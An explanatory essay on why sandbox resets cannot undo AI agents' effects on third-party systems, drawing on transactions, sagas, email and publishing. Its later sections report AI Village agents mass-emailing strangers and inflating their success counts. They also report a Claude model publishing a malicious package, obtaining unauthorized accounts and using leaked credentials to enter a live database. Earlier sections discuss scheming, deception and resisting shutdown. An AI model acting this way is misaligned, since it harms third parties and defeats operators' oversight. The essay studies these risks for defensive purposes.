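# Irreversible effects in third-party systems that environment resets cannot undo

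## Sandboxes, resets and agents limited to one episode

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, over many steps. It usually works inside a temporary computer environment, which the people running it wipe when the task ends. The wipe removes the agent's files and programs, but it doesn't undo changes the agent has made elsewhere, such as sending an email, moving money to another bank account or publishing an announcement that strangers have read. These changes are worth studying if only because someone may have to clean up after them. They also matter for AI safety because they bear on a tempting argument that an agent whose environment starts afresh each time has nothing to gain from looking beyond its current task.

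### Agents and their sandboxes

The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as a generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. To send an email, for example, it names the email tool and gives an address, a subject line and a message. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes its next call. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents, which run commands that delete files, install packages and edit code.

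Few operators (the people or organizations that run agents) would want those commands running on a machine they care about, so the commands run in a sandbox, an isolated and temporary computer environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". OpenAI explains in a technical report on the same incident that each run had its own sandbox, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. Network rules varied with the job, and some jobs had no internet access.

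According to Dong and colleagues, at each step of training an agent, the system starts tens or even hundreds of identical sandboxes from one saved state, lets the agent attempt the task in each, and then tears them all down.

A sandbox described as isolated can still allow outbound connections. In the coding product that Mistral's *Sandbox environment* documents, each session gets its own sandbox, and nobody can connect to it from the public internet. The agent inside can connect out, though, and it holds credentials for the user's repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. OpenAI also allows outbound connections by default in the sandboxes it hosts for developers, who can block them or limit them to a list of sites. Outbound connections are allowed on purpose, because an agent that could reach nothing outside its sandbox could not book a room or deliver code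 to the people who asked for it.

### What a reset restores and what it leaves

A reset returns a sandbox to a fixed starting state by restoring a saved copy or by deleting the sandbox and making a new one. An episode is one run of an agent from start to reset.

Much of the engineering interest in resets comes from testing. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how agents do on reasoning tasks, has a reset operation that may restore a snapshot of the files, clear temporary folders or restart services. Without it, hidden state from one task could carry over to a later one, and the scores would depend on the order of the tasks. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) instead starts every episode with a new session, a new environment and an empty workspace.

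A full restore of a sandbox covers the memory of its running programs as well as its files, and Dong and colleagues point out that the two have to be restored together. If only the files are restored, a program that is still running will have file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. The restore also has to include the agent's own record of the run: its instructions, its past tool calls and their results.

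Agent products differ in how much they restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems that can save and restore their progress. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, restore the conversation and the state of the work but not files. The coding assistant Cline restores project files, the task history or both, depending on what the user chooses. E2B, a sandbox provider, restores the whole file system and the memory of running programs. None of these designs restores mailboxes, payment systems or other organizations' databases.

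A reset also does not change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. In *AGIBenchmark*, the server may keep the same model loaded from one episode to the next, but it keeps none of the conversation. If the operator is training the model, the training program may change the weights in response to what happened in an episode, and the reset does not undo that change.

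A little notation keeps all this straight. Write the state of the world as a pair (L, X). L is local state, everything that the reset restores, and X is outside state, everything that it leaves as it is. A reset maps

(L, X) → (L₀, X),

where L₀ is the fixed starting state. Suppose the first episode begins at (L₀, X₀) and ends at (L₁, X₁). After the reset the state is (L₀, X₁), and the second episode begins there. The sandbox looks exactly as it did the first time, while the world around it does not. X also moves without any help from the agent, since suppliers answer their mail and hotels sell rooms to other people.

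The line between L and X depends on the reset. If a tool restores only project files, a program still running in the sandbox belongs to X. X also includes some things the operator owns. For example, OpenAI ran a shared package service outside its sandboxes, and agents in separate runs used it to leave one another notes, which remained after the runs ended. Third-party state is the part of X that belongs to people or organizations outside the operator's control, and it is the hardest part to restore.

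Suppose an operator asks an agent to organize an event. The agent emails a supplier, pays the supplier a 1,000-euro deposit, enters a reservation in a hotel's booking system and announces the event on a public website. The operator then deletes the agent's sandbox.

| Item | Who holds it | Part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Draft budget, downloaded price lists | Sandbox | L |
| Browser session, running scripts | Sandbox | L |
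| The agent's working record of the run | Sandbox | L |
| The email | Supplier | X, third-party |
| The 1,000 euro deposit | Supplier and its bank | X, third-party |
| The reservation | Hotel | X, third-party |
| The announcement | Website, and anyone who copied it | X, third-party |
| The supplier's belief that an order is coming | Supplier's staff | X, third-party |
| Any log of the run saved outside the sandbox | Operator | X |
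| The model's weights | Operator or model developer | X |

Everything the operator wanted from the agent is in X, outside the sandbox. Coding agents also leave their useful results outside the sandbox. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* includes a table of what survives a session, which shows that the sandbox's files are deleted with it, while branches, commits and pull requests (the forms in which programmers submit code changes) stay in the user's repository. The operator wants the agent to affect outside systems, but the same access also lets it cause unwanted effects there.

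Deleting the sandbox can also make cleaning up harder. If the booking reference was only in the agent's notes, it is lost, but the hotel still has the booking. A new agent that starts from L₀ with the same instructions has no record of the deposit and may pay it again. Wu and colleagues note more generally that restoring a saved state can combine an old internal state with a newer external state, a combination that may never have occurred in any normal run.

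*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that restores an agent's files whenever a command fails. In tests, the system recovered from every failure that Yan induced, but Yan states that no snapshot of the files can take back an email or a request to another company's server. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, makes the same point about payments, messages and records, which often have "no literal undo, because the agent does not own them". Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any means of rollback.

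### Why some researchers want a myopic agent

A myopic agent chooses its actions only for their results within the current episode. Interest in such agents comes from a worry about reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries things, receives a numerical score called reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the worry that a capable enough agent maximizing reward over its whole lifetime may decide to take control of whatever hands out the reward and stop anyone who could interfere. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the worry depends little on the task.

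A myopic agent works with a shorter sum. At step j of an episode with m steps, it picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m),

where r(j) is the reward at step j, and rewards in later episodes do not enter. Cohen and colleagues give this rule to their own design, an agent that works in a sealed room.

How far ahead an agent values reward affects whether it gains by resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day for as long as it runs, and values each day at a fraction γ of the day before. Its future reward is then worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If resisting shutdown is certain to work but loses the agent 9 units of reward today, the agent gains by resisting only if γ is above 0.9. Its future reward is worth 19 units at γ = 0.95, but only 1 unit at γ = 0.5. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*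 (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model of an agent that can confront the humans in charge of it, showing that the agent gains from confrontation only if γ is above some threshold. An agent that gives later episodes no weight is as far below such a threshold as it can be, at least when the gains from resisting would come in those episodes.

Deception is a related concern. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats it as giving up reward now for reward later, which a myopic agent has no reason to do, but adds that time-limited myopia can fail to rule deception out. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines models that perform well in training because doing so will help them, or other AIs, gain power afterwards. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of this for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that is trained with standard methods and understands its own situation.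 A model that deceives in this way needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, which a myopic agent does not have.

A model that cares only about reward in the current episode has less reason to seize power, but we can't expect much more safety than that from myopia. Carlsmith notes that such a model may still fake good behavior or try to escape if that raises the reward, especially when the episode is long. Mistral lets a session run for up to 24 hours, which gives an agent time to do a lot.

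It is also unclear how to produce a myopic agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which scores only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the agent reasons only about short-term results. Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition.

Reset-based myopia enforcement uses resets to keep an agent from gaining anything through effects that outlast the episode. If a reset restored everything, even an agent that cared about later episodes would have no way to influence them, so it might as well do its current task. But some effects can survive a reset, just as a chess player may remember the last game after the pieces return to their starting squares. The second episode starts from (L₀, X₁), and the agent's actions in the first episode helped determine X₁.

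### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the 2023 report, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit the developers have decided to call an episode, such as one game of chess, one conversation or one run between resets. The incentivized episode is the span of time whose results actually affect how training rewards or penalizes an action. Carlsmith lists resets among the things that make it easy to assume the two are the same.

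The period that developers call an episode can be shorter than the incentivized episode, which is the period over which training pushes an agent to maximize reward. Suppose developers call each day an episode and start a new run of an agent each day. Each run can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's run. Taking the 1 unit leaves today's run better off by 1 regardless of what yesterday's run did, so training that responds only to each day's own choice pushes the agent to take. But if every run gave, each run after the first would collect 10 units, compared with 1 if every run took. If the training process responds to that difference in any way, it pushes the agent to give, and the incentivized episode is then longer than a day.

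Which of these happens depends on the details of the algorithm. Carlsmith reports 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues on a dilemma of this sort. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a basic method, learned to take. Some trained with Q-learning, another standard method, learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward from later episodes. Selection among finished agents can have a similar effect. If a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, this somewhat favors agents that sacrifice early games to do better in the last, provided they have a way to do it.

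The two can also differ from the goal the agent learns. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time and might score just as well.

In the giving game, the 10 units need some route from one day to the next. A nightly reset rules out a route through L, so it must run through X, such as a supplier who remembers the last order or a hotel account that is still open. The questions are therefore what anyone can still put right in X once the sandbox is gone, and whether a reset that does not affect X can keep an agent from working towards anything beyond its current episode.

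## What it means that an effect cannot be undone

People often use the word "undo" for actions that leave the world in quite different conditions. Suppose the operator of the event-planning agent calls off the event after deleting the sandbox. The hotel can cancel the reservation, the supplier can return the 1,000 euros, and the website can take down the announcement.

### Restoring, compensating, deleting and waiting

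Restoration brings back the exact earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, set three requirements for it. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever restores the state must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent overwrites a price list in its sandbox, a reset meets all three requirements, since the saved copy contains the old list, the operator can put it back, and no outsider saw the new one. An audit log may meet only the first, because knowing an old value does not give anyone permission to write it back.

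Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. If the supplier refunds the deposit, the operator has its 1,000 euros again, but the bank records show two payments instead of none, and the supplier had the use of the money in between. The computer scientist Jim Gray explained in *The Transaction Concept* (1981) that good bookkeepers correct errors this way. They never alter the books, but mark the error and add a compensating entry, so that the books remain a complete history.

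Deleting the original leaves any copies in place. If a website takes down an announcement, a reader may still have a screenshot of it. Copies also build up inside software. *Always-On Agents* describes how a fact that a user has asked an agent to forget may still be in raw logs, summaries, cached prompts and memories shared with other agents.

Some effects also lapse, meaning they end by themselves after a time. If the hotel holds a room until 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody confirms, the room goes back on sale. This happens even if the operator never knew about the hold, but a guest the hotel turned away on Thursday still had to sleep somewhere else. Some agent memory systems give old records less and less weight, but this fading is different from lapsing because, as *Always-On Agents* points out, the records are still there and the right query can still bring them up.

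### Irreversible for the operator, or for anyone

An effect is irreversible for the operator if the operator cannot restore the earlier state alone, and irreversible for anyone if nobody could restore it even with everyone's cooperation. The hotel reservation is irreversible only in the first sense, because the operator has no access to the hotel's database but a hotel clerk can remove the reservation in a few seconds. The supplier's knowledge that the operator was planning an event is irreversible in both senses, because nobody can remove that knowledge from the supplier's staff, even if the supplier agrees to delete the email and keep quiet.

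An operator who needs the hotel's help can call, point to a contract or, as a last resort, go to court. None of these steps can make the supplier forget what it knows, so the operator can only offset any damage or hope there is none.

The commit point is the moment after which an action has reached an outside system and the operator alone can no longer withdraw it. It can come well after the agent acts. If a hotel's website allows cancellation until the day before arrival, the commit point for the reservation is the day before arrival. The operator can cancel only because the hotel allows it, and the hotel may change its terms.

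### Real actions and sagas

Database designers worked on these problems decades before AI agents existed. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. Gray sorted the actions inside a transaction by what the system has to do about them if the transaction fails. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database. Nobody can undo real actions once they have happened, and Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

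The system keeps a log of the old and new value of everything it changes so that it can undo protected actions. Gray compares this log to the string that Theseus unrolled on the way into the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid the walk in, but it did not bring the Minotaur back to life. For real actions, Gray instead has the system write the action in the log and carry it out only when the transaction commits, meaning the system has decided for good that the transaction stands.

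The rule works less well for a job that runs across several organizations. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a completed transaction with another company, so the travel agent cannot abort it and has to run a compensating transaction instead. Gray proposed that every booking return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it, and that the travel agent's system keep these in a log. If no automatic reversal exists, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". An AI agent could keep the same kind of log, if the log is stored outside the sandbox.

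Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, gave such jobs a name and a guarantee. A saga is a long job split into a sequence of smaller transactions, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which other people's transactions can run between. Either all of them finish, or the system runs compensating transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on, to amend the part that did. Suppose T₁ reserves a hall, T₂ orders food from a caterer and T₃ hires a band. If no band is free, the system runs

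T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁,

cancelling the food and then the hall. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) brings this method to AI agents, with a log of each agent's actions and a rollback that runs the paired compensations in reverse order.

A saga gets this flexibility by letting others see its changes before the whole saga finishes. In an ordinary transaction, nobody else can see a change until the whole transaction commits. Gray explains that if a second transaction could read the change and commit, and the first then failed, undoing the first would require undoing the second, which has already committed. In a saga, the caterer sees the order as soon as T₂ commits and may buy the fish. C₂ cancels the order, but the caterer still has the fish. A compensation can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. If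 the caterer refuses to cancel, the operator has to pay for the food even though the event isn't happening.

### Why a system must settle its own state before it sends

Engineers who build systems that survive crashes have faced a related problem. Such a system saves checkpoints, which are copies of its state, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes programs that recover this way while exchanging messages with one another and with an outside world that cannot roll back. For example, a printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed to a customer.

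Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at noon. At 12:05 it reads a guest list, counts 80 names and orders 80 meals from a caterer. It crashes at 12:06 and restarts from the noon checkpoint, with no record of having read the list or placed the order. The list has grown by then, so this time the program counts 90 names. The caterer still has the order for 80 meals.

If the caterer were another program in the same system, it could roll back too, to a moment before the order arrived. But if it had since sent messages of its own, their recipients would also have to roll back. In the worst case, every program returns to its starting state and all the work is lost, which engineers call the domino effect. A real caterer cannot roll back, so once the order has gone out, the program can stay consistent with the caterer only by never returning to a state from before it placed the order.

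The program therefore has to save more information before it sends the order. It can save a new checkpoint at 12:05, after counting the names. Or it can log every unpredictable event since noon, including the contents of the guest list, so that after a crash it would go through the same steps and arrive at 80 again. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem. The outside world may not be able to repeat incoming messages, so a common approach is to save each one before the program uses it. This saving slows down every exchange with the outside world. For an AI agent, the unpredictable events usually include the model's own text, since most systems pick its words partly at random.

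A sandbox reset deliberately creates the kind of state these protocols exist to prevent, because it returns the sandbox to a point before the agent sent its messages. Elnozahy and colleagues call a state consistent if, whenever it shows a message as received, it also shows the sender as having sent it. By that standard, (L₀, X₁) is inconsistent whenever someone outside received a message from the agent, however carefully the operator restored L₀. This is often harmless because the next agent never deals with the people who received the messages. It matters when the next agent does, as with the deposit that a new agent may pay twice.

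An operator can repair the mismatch by keeping a list of sent messages outside the sandbox and giving it to the next agent. But then the next agent has a memory of the last episode, which the reset had removed.

### How reachable the earlier state is

Researchers who study planning have a simple definition, which *POLAR* (2026) recounts: an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. Work in reinforcement learning turned this yes-or-no question into one of degree. In 2019 Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues published a revised version of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which proposes a penalty for agents that cut off possibilities unnecessarily. Write R(x; y) for how easily an agent in state x can reach state y. In the simplest case

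R(x; y) = βᴺ,

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and β is a number slightly below 1. If there is no way to get from x to y, R is 0. Now let s be the state the agent has brought about and b a baseline state for comparison. The penalty is the average, over all possible states z, of

max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0).

The agent is penalized for each state that is now harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and gets no credit for making other states easier to reach. With β = 0.9 and the starting state as the baseline, pushing a box that the agent can push back in one step lowers the reachability of the starting state from 1 to 0.9. Breaking a vase that nobody can mend lowers the reachability of every state with an intact vase to 0.

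If the baseline b is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one of the paper's examples, this gives the agent a reason to stop a person from eating sushi that arrives on a conveyor belt. If b is instead the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing from the start, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls may then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The paper's baseline is therefore the state that would result if the agent did nothing at that one step.

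The measure concerns what the agent itself can reach. For outside state, we also need to specify who is trying to reach it. The state without the hotel reservation may have a reachability of 0 for an operator working alone and close to 1 for the operator and the hotel together. The state in which the supplier has never heard of the event has a reachability of 0 for everyone. No operator could calculate these numbers for the real world, since nobody can list all its possible states. The formula is useful mainly because it makes clear that "reversible" is incomplete without saying by whom and compared with what.

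### What recent work on agents concedes

Waghmare and Sufi sort the tools that agents use into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 tool servers. Of the 203 that change anything, it lists 115 as irreversible and 31 as restorable. These figures are tentative because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. If the registry is wrong, it probably makes effects look easier to undo than they are.

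*Revisable by Design* (2026) acknowledges that an operator can only partly roll back an agent's changes to the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares several recent systems that restore agents more carefully and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

*Always-On Agents* found only 27 works with some means of rollback among 435, and even that count combines three different abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect that has already happened outside, such as a payment. The survey judges the last of these to be the rarest. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after something had gone wrong, or what resources it required. The survey treats its counts as estimates rather than a complete tally, but it searched specifically for work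 on rollback and deletion, so its search method is unlikely to explain the shortage.

### Five questions about an effect

An operator who wants to know whether it can undo something its agent did can ask five questions.

1. Who holds the state? If it is in the sandbox, a reset restores it. If it is elsewhere on the operator's own systems, the operator needs a backup. If a third party holds it, the operator needs that party's help, or a tool like the hotel's cancel button.
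2. Does an inverse exist? An inverse is an action that makes things as they would have been without the effect. A refund only offsets a payment, so it is compensation.
3. Has anyone copied it? A person's memory counts as a copy. Every copy has its own holder, so the questions start again for each one.
4. How long is the window? The hotel may accept cancellations until the day before arrival, and a mail service may allow a few seconds. If the effect will lapse by itself, the operator should find out when.
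5. Can the operator see it? The operator has to know that the effect happened, and afterwards it has to check that the inverse worked.

The questions about the window and about what the operator can see belong together. If the operator takes n minutes to notice an effect and a minutes to act on it, an inverse that is available for w minutes is of use only when

n + a < w.

An operator that needs 20 minutes to notice a mistake and 5 minutes to correct it can use a 24-hour cancellation period but not a 10-minute one. No cancellation period helps an operator that never sees the effect.

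### Three hard cases

Some mail services wait up to 30 seconds before sending an email so that the user can cancel it. Cancelling during the wait is a complete inverse because the recipient has no copy yet. The agent's email tool may already have reported the message as sent, so the commit point can come half a minute after the agent's last involvement. A reset stops the email if a mail program inside the sandbox is holding it, because the email is still local state, but the sandbox must be deleted before the wait ends. If the mail company's server is holding the email, it goes out on schedule even though the sandbox is gone. Deleting the sandbox may even close the browser session in which someone could have cancelled the email. The wait is also too short to help an operator who reviews the agent's work only at the end of a run.

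A post that the operator deletes before anyone reads it is harder to judge. Suppose the agent publishes the announcement at 3:00, the operator deletes it at 3:01, and the page's counter shows no views. If nobody copied the post, deleting it restored everything that matters. But the counter may not include subscribers who received the text by email, or programs that copy pages for search engines and web archives, so the operator cannot tell whether anyone copied the post. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. That rule is sensible for deciding whether an agent may post, since nobody knows beforehand who will read the post. But it is too pessimistic as a description of every deleted post, because some are deleted before anyone reads or copies them.

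Now suppose the agent cancels another guest's booking by mistake, and the hotel restores its database from a backup. The backup was made at midnight, when the hotel had 40 bookings. The agent cancelled one at 9 a.m., and 12 new guests had booked by noon. Restoring the backup brings back the cancelled booking but loses the 12 new ones. The hotel is back to its starting state, but it would have had 52 bookings if the agent had done nothing. It would do better to restore only the cancelled booking.

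Waghmare and Sufi produced the same kind of loss in experiments. After an agent edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it in all four. When both had changed the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added, although the database then looked just as it had before the agent made any changes.

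Gray noticed in 1981 that some of these conflicts go away if the log records the size of a change instead of the old value. Say the hotel has 30 free rooms, the agent takes 5 by mistake, and another customer takes 2, which leaves 23. Writing back the old value of 30 would give away the other customer's rooms, but adding 5 gives 28, which is correct. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method could be extended. Only the hotel can make either kind of correction, and the operator may never hear that it did. If the hotel's system has already emailed the guest to confirm the cancellation, restoring the booking does not unsend that email, and the guest may have found a room elsewhere.

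## Emails, public posts and published software

A hotel cannot unsend an email to a guest because the guest's email provider now has a copy, which the hotel has no right to delete. Public posts and published software are even harder to retract, since nobody may know how many copies exist or who has them.

### How an email leaves the sender's control

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) sets out the rules for passing messages between mail servers. For the email that the event-planning agent sent to the supplier, the sending server connects to the supplier's mail server, gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, transmits the text, and marks the end with a line containing only a period. The supplier's server must accept the whole message or refuse it. If it answers "250 OK", it is responsible for the message and must either deliver it or report that it could not.

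That answer is the commit point for an operator that runs its own mail server. With a service such as Gmail, the commit point comes slightly earlier, when the option to cancel expires.

SMTP, the protocol for sending email, has a reset command, RSET, which makes the receiving server discard a message that is still in progress. RSET has no effect on a message the server has already accepted. If the connection breaks, the server must cancel any unfinished transaction but must not undo a finished one.

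If a mail program inside the sandbox sends an email, deleting the sandbox can stop the email only until the supplier's server accepts it. The sandbox may also disappear after the server accepts the email but before its "250 OK" reply arrives. The supplier then has the email, but any log the operator keeps shows an unfinished attempt, so the next agent may send it again. Klensin requires servers to reply quickly at this step because a sender that stops waiting may send a duplicate.

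The protocol has no command for retrieving a sent message. Microsoft's Outlook has a recall function, but it works only if the sender and the recipient have mailboxes in the same organization, where one system controls both. It could not remove an email from the supplier's mailbox, and even inside one company the recipient may already have read the message. The "undo send" button in other mail programs cancels a message during a short delay before the program sends it.

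After the email is sent, the operator can write to the supplier again and ask it to ignore the first message. This is compensation, and it is often good enough, because a supplier that hears of a cancelled order within minutes has lost very little. It does not help people who object to having received an email at all.

### Thank-you notes from strangers

In December 2025, AI agents in AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, sent many people emails of that kind. Each agent has a computer, internet access and an email account, and pursues open-ended goals that the organizers set. From December 22 to 26, the goal was to do as many random acts of kindness as possible, and an act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

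AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organizers' own page on that week, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited "appreciation" emails to developers and educators. The page's day-by-day story is less reliable because an AI model wrote it and the organizers warn that it may contain mistakes. In that story, the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day but had only one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business. If that is accurate, the agents were mostly counting emails sent.

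Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one of the emails from the project's public records. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change. Within six minutes it had written and sent six paragraphs of thanks, without anyone reviewing whether the email should go out. It then confirmed that Gmail displayed "Message sent" and that its Sent folder count had risen from 58 to 59.

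Pike wrote publicly, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told them that spamming people is not kindness and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, answered that the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time, but that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. The team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. This could prevent similar emails, but it did nothing for people who had already received one, and an apology from the agents would also have been unsolicited.

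Willison objected to letting agents email strangers without human review. But he understood why the team had relied on an instruction instead of closing the agents' email accounts, since an agent with a web browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

The number of emails an agent tries to send can be a poor guide to how many people it reaches. In an earlier two-week stretch, AI Village agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained factual errors, but Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* explains that the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. When an address does not exist, the receiving server normally refuses the message or sends back a failure notice, so nobody reads it.

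### Copies of a public post

Pike complained about the email on Bluesky, a social network, and Willison reproduced both the complaint and the email on a blog. Gizmodo also ran a story. If Pike had later deleted the post, the copy on the blog would have remained. Within a day or so, an email in one person's mailbox had become public without any further action by the agent.

A post that is public from the start spreads faster, partly because software copies it automatically. Suppose the event-planning agent publishes its announcement at 3:00 with a private phone number in it, and the operator deletes the post at 5:00.

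| Copy | Who holds it | After the operator deletes the post |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | Website | Gone |
| Cached page | Readers' browsers, and companies that store pages to speed up delivery | Stays until it expires or someone clears it |
| Search result | Search engine | Stays until the engine checks the page again or grants a removal request |
| Archived page | Web archive | Stays unless the archive agrees to remove it |
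| Text in a feed reader or newsletter | Each subscriber | Stays |
| Screenshot or quotation | Anyone | Stays |

The cached page will expire on its own. The operator knows whom to ask about removing the search result and the archived page. But nobody has a list of the people who took screenshots, so the operator cannot ask them all to delete the phone number. Changing the number would be a better remedy, because it would make every copy of the old one useless. That remedy isn't available if the post contained something that cannot be changed, such as a person's medical history.

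Correcting a post, like deleting it, doesn't change the copies and quotations that already exist elsewhere. Tekofsky's post now says the agents attempted to send about 300 emails, but Willison's blog still quotes an earlier version, which said they "sent about 300 emails". It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes an earlier summary of the kindness week, in which the emails went to "famous programmers". The organizers' page now says "developers and educators". These differences are small, but someone reading only the older copies wouldn't know that the originals had changed.

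### A harmful package that stayed up for less than an hour

Published software spreads like a public post, but a copy can also run on the computer that downloads it. PyPI is the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Anyone with an account can upload a package, and other people's computers may install it automatically.

In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and couldn't reach the internet, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment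 had left the model with internet access. Anthropic disclosed the same day that two other Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1881. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. It then found a document instructing the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a package under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it.

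The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free phone number and then tried to get money to pay for one, including by searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Willison had worried about a similar case, in which an agent registers for an email account that its operator never gave it.

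The model published three versions of the package around action 1400, and 15 systems outside the test installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to look for harmful code. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials to the model, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing a second package.

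Anthropic had no part in the removal. It found the incident only in late July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's models. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

### What the removal restored

Taking the package down stopped further installs from PyPI, which mattered because later installers might not have been security companies working in sandboxes. But the 15 systems had already run the code. Many companies also keep mirrors (their own copies of parts of PyPI), and a mirror that copied the package during that hour might have kept it.

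Each security company could presumably remove the package by resetting its own sandbox. A reset would not have undone the leak at the company whose scanner had exposed credentials, because they were already at a collection point the model had set up elsewhere.

The company could still cancel the credentials and issue new ones, but it could not reverse the access that had already happened. It would have to search its records to find out what the model had read or changed. It also had to learn of the problem first, and Anthropic began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, well after PyPI had removed the package.

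Deleting Anthropic's test environment would not have undone any of this, and the model's PyPI and email accounts would have remained until someone closed them. Like the booking reference in the event example, the record of the run was worth keeping because without it Anthropic might never have known whom to warn.

### How Anthropic's account changed

In its July account, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test setup. It wrote that the model "believed" PyPI was part of the simulation, and judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. But it added that the model's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behavior. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in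 a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two failures in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It still said the setup had contributed. The September assessment also conceded that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed when its only evidence was what the model had written.

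To compare the model's reasoning during the run with its judgment of the same evidence afterwards, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

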